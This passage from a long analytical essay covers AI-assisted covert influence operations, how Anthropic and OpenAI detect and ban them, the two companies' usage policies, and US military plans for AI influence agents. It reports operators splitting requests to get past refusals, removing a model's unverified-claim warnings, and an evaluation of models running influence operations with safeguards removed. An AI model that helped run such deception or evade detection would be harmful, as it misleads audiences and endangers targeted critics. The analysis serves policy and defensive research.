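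One possible ground for the ban is that the users tried to hide their identities from Anthropic, though deceiving a supplier is a different wrong from deceiving an audience. The other is that Anthropic treats these outlets, which it describes as sanctioned, as arms of a state that runs influence operations. A company may reasonably refuse such customers, but it is then judging who they are, not whether this particular script misleads anyone. To apply that approach consistently, Anthropic would have to decide which of the world's many state-funded broadcasters count as propagandists. Whether an openly branded broadcast breaks Anthropic's rules at all depends on the wording of those rules.

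The truth test may still apply to some of this work. In an operation tied to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. An editor who has checked a claim can remove its warning as part of ordinary journalism, but doing so without checking misleads the audience about how much is known, even if the claim later proves correct.

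Anthropic could not determine how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude. The pieces it traced ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to the broadcast script. Across all nine operations, it found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content through radio and global television. Unlike a network of fake personas, an established broadcaster doesn't have to build an audience from scratch.

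### The gray zone

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) uses the term "gray zone" for requests that are innocent or abusive depending on their context. Anvilogic's summary of the report, *OpenAI Tracks Phish, Malware Tooling, And Low-Reach Influence Campaigns* (2025), places most of the attempted abuse in this zone and gives translation and dual-use code as examples. ChatGPT generally refused openly malicious requests, so an operator's successful requests would tend to look ordinary.

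The next table gives four such requests. The first, from OpenAI's February report, concerns Rybar, a Russian media network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The second is from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the third from Anthropic's investigation of a French advertising agency, and the fourth from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

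| Request | Who might make it innocently | What made it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Write seven short posts at once | A press officer who wants a choice of drafts | Six of them appeared on X under six different accounts |
| Promote a research institute on social media | The institute's publicity staff | 34 of 36 sampled articles on its website were copied from elsewhere |
| Rewrite news stories for readers in other countries | A news agency | About 70 sites that posed as independent newsrooms belonged to one operator |
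| Find public information about a Chinese dissident | A journalist preparing an interview | The same users asked for insults directed at him |

In each row, the suspicious fact lies outside the request. A language model that judges one message at a time could not have detected the first three, however good its training. It might have detected the fourth if both requests came in the same conversation, and ChatGPT did refuse to write personal attacks on the dissident.

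Making a model stricter has a limited effect. If ChatGPT refused to write seven posts at once, it would inconvenience press officers, and Rybar's user could still ask for the posts one at a time. OpenAI says its investigators instead study "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

### How investigators infer intent

Some operators state their intentions. A man in rural Bangladesh, who ran an automated fake-news operation through 29 Claude accounts, wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Three Iranian users tried to hide their location but repeatedly named the state institutions they worked for. Such an admission is strong evidence because people seldom gain by falsely confessing to deception. A claim of good intentions deserves much less weight. The Zurich researchers told their model that Reddit users had consented, and the Malaysian platform called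 itself a defence against disinformation.

Most users don't admit what they are doing, so investigators look at what an account does over time. Voter profiles alone suggest a pollster or a campaign office, but those explanations are hard to believe when the same account also works on a thousand fake identities. Infrastructure can also connect activities that look separate. In the case of the French advertising agency, Anthropic linked roughly 70 invented newsrooms to a single account through their shared hosting.

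Evidence from outside the company often determines what investigators conclude about an account. OpenAI's investigation of the International Burke Institute, which appears in the table, began with a few promotional posts. The institute claimed to be an Israeli community of experts and listed famous academics such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. ChatGPT had not written the articles on the institute's website, so investigators could not use OpenAI's own records to show that the articles were copied. They had to compare them with the originals, and found that an article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

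Outsiders sometimes provide the first lead. INPACT, a group whose project All Eyes on Wagner investigates Russian networks, tipped Anthropic off about a man in the Central African Republic who was producing pro-Russian material for a local radio station. INPACT's reporting also independently confirmed who was involved. OpenAI had earlier acknowledged its own reliance on outsiders in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), which credits work shared by its peers.

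Even good evidence about an operation may not show who sponsored it. Dark Clark's operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group, and claimed credit for stunts that others had already linked to Politology. OpenAI still could not determine whether the two were the same organisation. It also found that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the Burke Institute at conferences, but did not claim to know whether they were accomplices or had been deceived. OpenAI seems right to have been cautious, since Dark Clark's researchers would have looked like willing participants to anyone who saw only their articles.

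### Honest users who look like operators

The same methods can flag people who study influence operations. Kao and colleagues had three models write attacks on US government press releases, and GPT-4 alone produced 44,712 of them. To OpenAI, this would look like large-scale propaganda. IO Factory's instructions to its operator agents would look worse, because they explicitly describe a covert campaign. Olejnik and colleagues ran their agents on an open-weight model, so no provider was watching, but if a team used a commercial model for the same work, its instructions would look like an admission that it was running a real campaign.

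Location and language are also unreliable signs. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the users behind Dark Clark and the Burke Institute connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. An independent Russian journalist using ChatGPT to analyse state propaganda would also need a VPN and would be writing in Russian about the same subjects.

A simple calculation shows why a company should not ban people on the strength of an automated alarm. Suppose that 100,000 accounts use a model for political writing or audience analysis, and that 100 of them belong to covert operations. If a detector catches 90 percent of the covert accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it flags

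covert accounts: 100 × 0.90 = 90

honest accounts: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999.

Only about 8 percent of the flagged accounts would be covert. These numbers are invented, but any detector of something rare has this problem, and it gets worse as honest use grows. Human investigators can clear many of the 999 if they have evidence beyond the request that triggered the flag.

There is little public evidence of how often Anthropic or OpenAI wrongly block a researcher. Published cases are a poor guide because companies choose notable, well-supported ones. Losing access in the middle of an election project could seriously harm a researcher, and others who fear being blocked may avoid the subject or move to an open-weight model. Registering such projects in advance would help, but the company would have to check the institution behind each application, because the operators in Malaysia could also have applied.

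### The cost of waiting for proof

Investigators who want to be sure have a reason to wait. A hashtag that turns up on Blogspot or a generated comment posted under six names is strong evidence, but it exists only after the operators publish something. The earlier a company acts, the more it has to rely on ambiguous requests.

Several bans came late. The former editor in the Moldovan case spread fabricated claims before the September 2025 election. Anthropic says the disruptions in its report began in December 2025, so the ban came at least two months after the vote. In the second case in OpenAI's October 2026 report, Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. According to Antoniuk, the first article OpenAI identified appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026, the same month as the report.

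The user who wanted to discredit Takaichi still had access to ChatGPT about two weeks after it refused to help. OpenAI doesn't say when it banned the account, so its investigators may have missed it at first or chosen to watch it. Leaving the account open produced better evidence in this case, but any delay was bad for the dissidents whom the user's colleagues were harassing.

Anthropic says it disrupted the French agency's network early, before it could build a real audience. By then, the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but hardly anyone had read them. This suggests that "early" in these reports refers to the size of an operation's audience rather than the amount of work Claude had done for it.

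### What outsiders can check

Anyone can repeat part of this work. Anthropic published a sample of the French agency's websites, OpenAI printed pairs of copied articles and originals, and the Bolivian government's denial is public. The companies do not publish the prompts, the account records or the reasoning that connects a user to an institution. They have good reasons, including users' privacy and the risk of teaching operators how investigators found them. Outsiders can therefore confirm that a fake newsroom existed more easily than they can confirm who ran it.

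Independent investigations sometimes fill part of that gap. In July 2026, INPACT reported invoices showing that Politology had been paying for ChatGPT and Claude. The invoices support Anthropic's finding that the man in the Central African Republic worked for Politology, but Lautman points out that they did not establish whether those accounts were connected to Dark Clark.

Outside checking is most needed when a company investigates its own critics. In a separate case, OpenAI exposed influence operators from China who criticised the construction of American data centres. A connected network of probably fake accounts claimed that ChatGPT's user data had been compromised. OpenAI called that claim entirely false and found no meaningful spread beyond the operation. It may well be right on both points, but it was investigating its own accusers, and its business depends on data centres.

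OpenAI acknowledged that the operation exploited many people's existing concerns about energy prices and local effects. A resident who sincerely opposes a new data centre may therefore post almost the same sentences as a covert account, and the two can be told apart only from the private records. An independent reviewer with access to those records could check the attribution. The reviewer would also need a sample of the suspicious accounts that investigators chose to leave open, because the published bans contain no information about operations the investigators missed.

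## The usage rules of Anthropic and OpenAI compared

Whether investigators were right to close an account depends partly on the usage policy its user had accepted, which lists what customers may and may not do with an AI company's models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Both companies forbid covert influence operations. They disagree about a campaign that tells the truth under its own name but uses AI to write to thousands of voters.

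### Anthropic's rules on deception

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company had already banned fake accounts and fabricated news sites, but the restrictions were spread across its rules on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic has now combined them in one section that covers both commercial and political deception.

Under that section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, customers may not use Claude to run invented people, outlets or organisations that mislead an audience about who is speaking or how many others agree. They may not hide who sponsors a message meant to sway the public or officials, or spread it through outlets that only look independent. They also may not plant such material where search engines and AI systems will pick it up, for example on sites that seem to confirm one another. A chatbot that finds the same claim on five sites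 may repeat it as well supported, much as readers in Moldova could mistake one editor's story for several.

Anthropic also forbids customers from building, maintaining or selling tools designed for such campaigns. This is probably the most useful rule for an investigator, because it applies before anyone has posted anything. Building the Malaysian platform, with its dashboard for a thousand fake accounts, would have broken the rule even if the operators had never switched the platform on.

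These rules closely follow the test of openness. Separate sections on disinformation and elections cover truth, forbidding misleading claims about people, institutions, events, candidates and voting. Method gets the least attention. Anthropic bans products that impair people's decisions through "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques", and practices that exploit someone's age, disability or economic situation. But it puts both rules in a section on fraud, next to pyramid schemes and predatory lending, and either would be hard to apply to a signed advertisement that plays on fear, such as "Daisy".

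The present wording is also hard to apply to the script that a Russian state broadcaster aired under its own name. If the script was accurate, nothing in the deception section covers it. Anthropic has a stronger basis for objecting in its rule against access from countries it doesn't serve, which include Russia, but that rule would also exclude an honest Russian newspaper.

### OpenAI's limits on campaigning

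OpenAI bans manipulation, deceit, impersonation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities in broad terms, while Anthropic lists specific tactics. OpenAI also bans political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization activities" (efforts to keep people from taking part).

OpenAI's ban on campaigning covers only messaging at scale. The help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if the advocacy is only implied. The rule applies to all users, whether or not they work for a campaign. OpenAI doesn't say how many messages count as scaled.

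Under OpenAI's rules, a campaign may use ChatGPT to summarise polls, prepare internal memos, analyse trends, brainstorm slogans and help with a speech that a person will deliver. Other uses are banned even when the messages are true. A campaign may not generate emails, texts or posts at scale, run a public chatbot or connect its messages to software that sends them. OpenAI also rules out segmented messages, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent", and doesn't let campaigns use its models to work out which voter or audience should get which message.

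OpenAI's stated reason is that the public, civil society and governments need more time to adapt to AI. A stronger argument is that sending each voter a different message makes a campaign harder for the public to examine, even when every recipient knows who sent theirs. When a candidate gives a speech, reporters and opponents hear it and can answer it. When ten thousand voters each get a different email, nobody outside the campaign sees the whole set, and the candidate can stress tax cuts to one household and new spending to the house next door without writing anything false.

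The ban on tailoring campaign messages burdens honest campaigners. A small party can't tailor ten thousand emails by hand, while a rich one can pay a consultancy to do it with older software. Commercial advertisers, such as a shoe shop, face no comparable ban. There is also little reason to single out tailoring, since personal information barely added to the persuasive effect in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. There is better evidence for the rule about choosing recipients, because chatbots persuade some people much more easily than others.

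The two companies also differ on turnout. Suppose a party openly publishes true stories about long queues, hoping that its opponents' supporters will stay at home. Anthropic forbids suppressing turnout "through deception or intimidation", and this party has used neither. OpenAI's ban on demobilisation has no such condition. Neither company's policy clearly covers the election office that sends correct opening hours only to streets that favour the governing party, because its notice contains no advocacy and no falsehood. OpenAI might treat it as election interference, a term its policy leaves undefined.

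### How the companies came to differ

Anthropic used to be the stricter of the two on political content. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) banned promoting any candidate, party, issue or position, as well as lobbying officials. Read literally, it barred a resident from asking Claude to improve a letter to her representative about a bus route. Anthropic's *Updating our usage policy* had presented such wording as a clearer definition of a ban the company had always had.

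By August 2025 Anthropic had decided to narrow its blanket ban. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), it defended the ban as appropriate when the risks were unknown, but said users had found that it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025 Anthropic prohibited only political uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that involved voter and campaign targeting.

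Anthropic's explicit ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" lasted fourteen months. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new texts and found that Anthropic had dropped the ban. Anthropic had also removed automatically published content from its list of high-risk uses, which require human review and disclosure that AI was used. A website that is open about who owns it can now publish Claude's articles without meeting those requirements, though the French agency's seventy invented newsrooms would still break the rule against hiding a common source.

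OpenAI's concern with scale is older. Kim Malfacini, who helped write its rules, told *The New York Times* that campaigns could use its tools and "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow", according to a post on OpenAI's forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*. The line on campaigning in OpenAI's late 2025 *Usage policies* is the same as today's, and the *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) mentions no change to it.

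### Four requests under both policies

The table compares the two policies on particular requests. It gives the most likely reading of each policy's wording, which isn't necessarily how the company would enforce it.

| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Map a suspected bot network from public posts | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| Summarise the concerns of a district's voters | Allowed if the results are aggregated | Allowed for internal use |
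| Draft 10,000 truthful, tailored campaign emails | Probably allowed if the sponsor is named; unclear whether they must mention AI | Banned |
| Write sample propaganda to train a detector | Training needs authorisation; unclear whether the texts are allowed | Training probably allowed; unclear whether the texts are |

Suppose an analyst at a charity wants to know which accounts behind 50,000 public posts copy one another. Anthropic's surveillance rules forbid tracking a person's online activities or associations without consent, even through previously collected data. The accounts may belong to bots, paid operators or sincere people who share a slogan, and the analyst can't tell which until she has done the work. Anthropic exempts aggregated analysis, content moderation, authorised security research and journalism, and one of these will usually fit. It doesn't name academic or charitable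 research, so she would have to argue that hers counts as one of the four. She could probably also name whoever runs the network in a published exposé, since Anthropic forbids unmasking pseudonymous people only when the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them.

Anthropic's rules forbid some of what the analyst might want to do next. They ban picking out content for a government to censor. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, Anthropic's guidance on models that carry out tasks by themselves, also bans reporting users or content in bulk. This presumably protects people from organised false complaints, but it would also stop her from having Claude report 400 fake accounts, even with good evidence. How she got the posts also matters, because customers may not get round another platform's terms.

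OpenAI has no such list of exemptions. It forbids classifying individuals by their social behaviour, which includes deciding that an account posts like a machine. If the account turns out to belong to a person, the rule seems to apply. OpenAI probably doesn't want to ban this work, since its own investigators do it and publish the results, but a cautious university lawyer could read the policy that way. Someone doing the same analysis for an intelligence agency would need OpenAI's approval first.

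The rules on analysing voters' concerns are simpler as long as the analyst studies groups. She may give either model a set of survey answers and ask for the main worries. OpenAI's rule on sensitive attributes prohibits asking ChatGPT to infer each respondent's religion. OpenAI also prohibits asking which voters should get a leaflet on heating, although finding that pensioners worry about heating bills counts as permitted trend analysis. A campaign manager who reads that finding can quickly work out who should get the leaflet, so the rule mostly prevents a campaign from automating that step for thousands of people. It does not stop a covert campaign from requesting the same summary without disclosing its purpose.

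The 10,000 emails break OpenAI's rules in two ways, because they are scaled and individualised. Emails that aren't about a candidate, party or ballot measure, such as a health department's vaccination reminders, would fall outside the definition of campaigning. A charity's emails urging people to support a bill are harder to classify, because OpenAI also bans lobbying but doesn't define it on the help page.

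Anthropic's policy does not clearly forbid these emails if the party signs them and their claims are true, but the source of the personal details could still be a problem. A party that tailors its emails to answers people gave in its own survey is less likely to break the policy than one that tracks their social media posts without consent. It is also unclear whether the emails fall under a ban on automated messages to voters at scale that "conceal their artificial origin". A candidate's signature under an email that Claude wrote might count as concealment, or as ordinary practice, since staff have long written letters for politicians to sign. A careful party would add a line saying that AI had helped.

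The sample propaganda resembles the texts that Kao and colleagues produced, and OpenAI's rules are more permissive than Anthropic's about training a detector on such text. Anthropic forbids using Claude's outputs to train an AI model without its authorisation. Its examples, such as distillation (training one model on another's answers), suggest that it mainly wants to stop rivals from copying Claude. But a detector is also an AI model, so the researcher needs permission. OpenAI restricts training only for models meant as alternatives to its own models or services. Most propaganda detectors would be allowed, although a general moderation model might count as a substitute for the moderation tools that OpenAI offers developers.

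Generating sample texts for research raises a separate difficulty, because Anthropic forbids creating misleading information about a person or institution, even if nobody spreads it. It allows clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, but this exception appears only in its rule on impersonation and doesn't mention labelled research samples. A researcher who invents all the organisations, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did, has a better argument that the texts are allowed, because the falsehoods aren't about a real person or institution.

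OpenAI bans deceiving people, which labelled samples in a closed dataset don't do. However, its definition of campaigning covers generating messages as well as distributing them. Generating a few thousand sample posts against a real candidate would therefore break the campaigning rule as written, while the attacks on government agencies in Kao and colleagues' work would not count as campaigning.

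### Where defenders have explicit permission

Anthropic's rules on computer security show what a clearer rule could look like. Customers may look for flaws in systems they own or have the owner's permission to test. If automatic safeguards block this work, customers can apply to the Cyber Verification Program to have the safeguards adjusted. Anthropic has a similar programme for the life sciences.

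The policy names no such programme for influence research. Its exemptions for journalism, content moderation and aggregated analysis apply only to the surveillance section, and the section on deceptive campaigns has none. The policy therefore gives some explicit protection to researchers who study existing accounts, but not to those who write test material.

OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners, based on who they are, what they want to do, which safeguards would apply and what they promise. An influence researcher could ask for one, though OpenAI's example is national security and law enforcement. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes Daybreak, a programme that gives state election authorities and makers of voting systems free special access to models for cyber defence. An election office can use it to look for weaknesses in its software, but the programme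 doesn't cover rumours about when polling stations close.

The lack of an exemption would matter less if the models rarely turned researchers away, but there is little evidence on this. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent, or about one mistake in 600. But Anthropic's examples of legitimate requests, campaign content and civic resources, are much easier to tell from abuse than a request for 500 labeled false posts, so the scores may be a poor guide to how the models treat influence researchers.

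### The case for verified access

Anthropic could extend its verification programmes to influence research, and OpenAI could let researchers apply for its exceptions under published criteria. The main advantage is that a company would know who was behind an account before its detector flagged it. With a register of known projects, the company could clear some of the honest users flagged by mistake.

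Such a register has become more valuable because, as Rijo points out, Anthropic used to act when it learned of a violation and may now act when it suspects one. The company has also added milder responses, including a warning, and says that an automatic block doesn't in itself show a violation. A researcher with a semester's work in an account would still prefer to settle the matter beforehand.

Access would also improve the research. IO Factory ran on an open-weight model, so its simulated campaigns show little about what the best commercial models would do in the same role, which defenders would want to know.

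Deciding what to verify is difficult. Security testers can show the owner's consent, but influence researchers have no equivalent document, and their credentials are a poor substitute. A company might well have approved the Zurich team because it belonged to a real university. It might well also have approved the operators of the Malaysian platform if they had won the government contract they wanted.

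A good programme would therefore set conditions on what researchers do. Generated texts would stay in a closed dataset or simulation. Any test on real people would need their consent, or at least a debriefing and the permission of whoever runs the community. The provider could compare the prompts with the approved plan but couldn't see where the texts went afterwards, so the researchers' institution would have to answer for that and lose access if the researchers broke the terms.

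Independent researchers worry instead that the company would be choosing who may study the persuasive power of its own products, and that it could turn down a critic and give a technical reason. Large universities could apply easily, while exiled journalists and small investigative groups like INPACT might lack the paperwork. OpenAI lets users appeal enforcement decisions, but it reviews those appeals itself. An outside panel would be more credible for disputes about research access.

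Verified access seems worth having for generating test material, where the current rules are least clear and the output is easiest to misuse. Analysts who only study existing posts shouldn't have to register. Anthropic could help them by adding research to its surveillance exemptions, and OpenAI could help by adopting a similar list.

### Manipulation in the companies' safety frameworks

Besides usage policies, which restrict customers, the largest AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, in which they commit to testing new models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on whether these frameworks should cover persuasion.

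The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and rated each from low to critical. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. It said it would address the risk through the Model Spec (its description of how its models should behave), its restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Although the ban on scaled campaign messaging appears on a help page, it is part of what OpenAI offered in place of a risk threshold for the model itself.

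Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. The threshold is based on what a model can do, so it applies even if nobody has yet broken a rule.

Whether a model reaches a company's threshold depends heavily on what counts as substantial. The persuasion-optimised model in Hackenburg and colleagues' study moved volunteers' opinions considerably, while the covert chatbot tested by Velez and colleagues had almost no effect. A company that relied on the first kind of experiment would reach its threshold much sooner than one that relied on the second. Debunkers and deceivers use the same ability, so a threshold can help a company decide when a model needs stronger safeguards,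 but not which customers to refuse.

Before launching Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Anthropic tested whether models could plan and run a multi-step influence operation without human prompting. It reported in April 2026 that its latest models refused nearly every task with their safeguards and training in place. When it removed the safeguards to measure raw ability, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, of the models tested, completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic judged that these two models would still need substantial human direction. In another test, which simulated a human operator's step-by-step approach, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90 percent. A persistent operator could still do a lot with the remaining responses, so Anthropic also monitors models once they are in use.

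### Enforcement and open-weight models

Researchers at the Mozilla Foundation tested OpenAI's ban on campaigning with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription and got personalised campaign advertisements for a US election within about five minutes. This early test of older safeguards produced only a few advertisements rather than a mass mailing. But a ban on large-scale campaigning is hard to enforce one conversation at a time, because each request for a single email may look like permitted help with writing.

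More recent figures suggest that open violations are rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 percent of US conversations on the company's consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002 percent were requests that broke its election rules. If that rate held for the whole sample, it would mean five conversations. The figure is reassuring about ordinary users, but it is a share of conversations, and one account can produce text for a thousand fake voters. It also leaves out requests that look harmless, such as the staff reports that Dark Clark's operators wrote with ChatGPT.

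Anthropic and OpenAI can enforce their policies because every prompt passes through systems they control or supervise, so they can refuse a request, record it and close the account. Almost none of this enforcement is possible with open-weight models. Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer receives no prompts, has no account to close and can't recall the copy. Users can also retrain their copy until it no longer refuses requests.

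Developers of open-weight models can still attach conditions to the download. Meta's terms for Llama 3 forbid disinformation and fake online engagement, yet Insikt Group traced CopyCop's articles to that family of models. To enforce them, Meta would have to identify the operators and find a court that could reach them, which is unlikely if they work with Russian military intelligence. A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can set and enforce its own rules, but CopyCop's operators appear to have run their models themselves.

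Strict rules burden honest users more than determined operators. A political party that obeys OpenAI's ban loses a cheap way to write to voters, while a covert campaign can switch to Qwen. The rules still have some effect, since many operators keep using ChatGPT and Claude despite the risk, presumably because they find them better or more convenient, and investigators can then learn about the whole operation from their prompts. If an operator works only on private machines, the platforms where the posts appear usually have the first chance to intervene.

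## Military influence operations and the dispute over who sets the limits

US Special Operations Command has drawn up a list of technology it hopes to buy within five to seven years. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Document*, published in August 2025, the list includes AI agents for military information support operations (MISO), the US military's term for its efforts to influence foreign audiences.

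The agents would follow online discussion, analyse it and answer posts with messages that serve the command's objectives. They would also "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce material that others could cite in support of friendly ones. If people tried to discredit the command's messages, the agents would look into their profiles, networks and systems, then write messages aimed at those people. Planners could rehearse campaigns on simulated populations, as in IO Factory, but the simulations would model entire societies. The command wants all this because online debate moves too fast for military personnel to keep up.

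Much of this is monitoring and audience analysis, which a defender would do too. The plan for critics is harder to justify. Some people who try to discredit a military's messages are hostile propagandists, but others are fact-checkers and researchers doing defensive analysis of its campaigns. Access to their "systems" could even mean hacking their computers, though the command did not specify this. "Suppress" is also ambiguous, since it could mean out-arguing critics or burying their arguments under a mass of posts.

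Dan Lessard, a spokesman for the command, told The Intercept that all its AI tools come under the Defense Department's Responsible AI framework, which requires human oversight and decision-making. He also said its internet-based MISO complies with US law and policy and does not target the American public. His reply addresses the authority test, at least from the American side, but he did not promise that the messages will be true or that the agents will identify themselves. The list shows what the command wants, but it is not evidence that the command has bought or used such a system.

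### Where RAND expects AI to help

RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, interviewed experts and held a workshop to find out what military influence staff need. In *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025), RAND concludes that generative AI can greatly improve analysis, planning and assessment, and help staff produce content more efficiently. RAND does not expect it to add many new abilities. Military staff already study audiences, write messages, answer hostile narratives and run social media campaigns, and AI would let them do more of this, faster.

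RAND's full report gives specific examples of how a team might use generative AI, according to The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025). The team might test messages on a chatbot that stands in for the audience, clone an enemy commander's voice to get his troops to surrender, or send tailored messages to people who know terrorist fighters, asking them to help with deradicalisation.

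The cloned voice fails the tests of truth and openness, yet many people would accept it if it ended a battle without more killing. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official now at Georgetown University, told The Intercept that he would not worry much about misleading foreign soldiers about the day and direction of a raid. Armies have long deceived each other this way. Deceiving civilians needs a much better justification because they are not fighting. The command's interest in modelling entire societies suggests that it has civilians in mind too.

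RAND found that the Pentagon had no department-wide plan for using generative AI in influence work. Users lacked training, and the rules on who may do what were unclear. RAND recommends clearer guidance, including guidelines for using AI-generated material, but most of its advice is about buying the technology faster and with better coordination. The Pentagon office for irregular warfare that commissioned the study probably wanted that advice. If purchasing moves faster than the guidance, units will have the software before anyone has decided who must approve its output.

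### How the military approves and measures its campaigns

The military already has a detailed approval process for MISO. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Africa Command Military Information Support Operations* (2025) describes this process at the command responsible for most US military activity in Africa. Each MISO programme sets out its objectives, its audience, the themes to stress or avoid, how to attribute the messages, and who pays. The under secretary of defense for policy, a senior civilian, approves the programme. Commanders can then delegate approval of each "series" to the lowest practical level. A series is all the messages and actions intended to change one audience's behaviour.

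The inspectors reviewed three series of messages from the 2024 financial year and found that Africa Command had planned, conducted and measured them as the rules require. The rules require measures of performance, such as how many messages staff sent, and measures of effectiveness, which track changes in the audience. The Pentagon blacked out the recommendations and much of the detail before releasing the evaluation in February 2026, so the public can learn that Africa Command measured its results but not what they were. Compliance also doesn't show that the messages were true or that readers knew who had sent them.

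This process would be harder to apply to AI agents. An officer can read every leaflet in a series before it goes out, but an agent that answers strangers' posts in real time would write its replies after the officer had approved the series. Lessard's promise of human decision-making could mean that a person approves each reply, which would give up much of the speed the command wants, or that a person approves the general plan and the agent does the rest.

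People who could supervise the agents are scarce. The inspector general reported in 2023 that vacancies had reduced the capacity of the command's centre for online MISO, and in 2024 that the Army was not recruiting, training or keeping enough specialists to meet demand. The 2023 evaluation also recommended that the Pentagon define internet-based MISO and set standards for it, so the category Lessard used in his statement was still poorly defined two years earlier.

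Researchers outside the military have studied some of the campaigns directly. In 2022 Renée DiResta helped analyse well over 100 accounts linked to the Pentagon that Twitter and Meta had removed. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) describes seven news-style websites that appear to belong to a newer effort.

| | Network exposed in 2022 | Newer websites |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Invented people and coordinated posts | Paid advertising |
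| Disclosure | Some linked sites named US Central Command, but the invented people hid their sponsor | At least two sites mention US government funding, but not the military |
| Audience | Almost no engagement | More than 67 million views on X |

The evidence linking the sites to the Pentagon is mainly shared code and advertising records. General Dynamics Information Technology, a contractor that ran earlier websites for the military, was buying Google advertisements for all seven sites. DiResta notes that this doesn't prove who ordered or controlled the articles. The Pentagon reviewed its secret online campaigns after the 2022 exposure, which may explain why the newer sites do not seem to use invented people to promote them.

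Most of the views went to Entorno Diario, a site for Latin America that has since closed. Its 227 posts on X drew more than 56 million views, or about 247,000 each. Its English account published similar content and averaged 18 views per post. DiResta infers from gaps like this that someone paid for the audience. The views therefore measure how much advertising the campaign bought, and they would count as performance rather than effectiveness under the military's own rules.

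DiResta checked 42 of the site's promoted articles and found only one major factual error. The slant came from which stories the site chose and how its writers connected them. About 70 percent of the 553 articles she recovered mentioned China, and none appeared to present its role in Latin America favourably. One article took two true facts, the murder of a woman in Bogotá and a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital, and connected them because the woman had to go to another hospital further away. A rule requiring accuracy would have allowed nearly all of this material, just as it failed to stop chatbots from arranging true claims to suggest a false conclusion.

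Some readers sensed that something was wrong and asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, about particular claims. Grok assessed the claims but did not identify the US government as the funder in any reply DiResta reviewed. Across the network, she found only one user who had worked out who was paying. A funding notice on a website provides little transparency when most people see only the advertisement.

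### The case for offence

Yayboke argues in *Channeling Augustus* that the United States uses AI too little for offensive operations. He says that rivals already use AI agents to undermine fragile democracies, and that "the best defense is a good offense". Yayboke is a fellow at CSIS, a Washington think tank, and chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, so he may have a commercial interest in the tools he recommends.

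Yayboke thinks commentators pay too much attention to what a message contains and too little to who receives it and when. He proposes using AI agents to identify influential sources in heavily censored countries, such as China, Russia and Iran, and to follow what people there discuss. Human reviewers would check the agents' choice of sources, and the agents would then suggest when and where to send a message. The persuasion experiments offer some support for this, since finding receptive people may matter more than tailoring arguments to them.

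William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, made a related argument to The Intercept, saying that China and Russia are running large AI-enabled campaigns and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses". He seems right about speed, because a government that answers thousands of false posts by hand will usually answer too late. But it could use AI to find those posts and draft replies under its own name, so the need for speed doesn't justify hiding the sender.

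Yayboke argues that the United States should not use these tools at home, that its messages should never encourage or excuse harm to civilians, and that people should keep control at several points. None of these limits requires a message to be true or to identify its source, and he writes that the country "does not have to play fair" against foreign targets who show no restraint themselves. That reasoning might apply to a Russian propaganda office, but it doesn't apply to Ukrainians, who saw advertisements for one of the sites DiResta studied, or to the citizens of other friendly countries.

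### Lost credibility and imitation

In 2024, Reuters revealed that the Pentagon had run a secret social media campaign against China's Sinovac vaccine during the Covid pandemic. According to The Intercept, American officials feared the vaccine would bring Asian countries closer to China, so the campaign used invented accounts to call it fake, although the World Health Organization had described it as safe and effective. The campaign failed the truth and openness tests and exploited people's fears about their health. Anyone who went unvaccinated because of it took a medical risk for the sake of a contest between two governments. The campaign also gives people in those countries a good reason to doubt the next American health warning, even if it is accurate.

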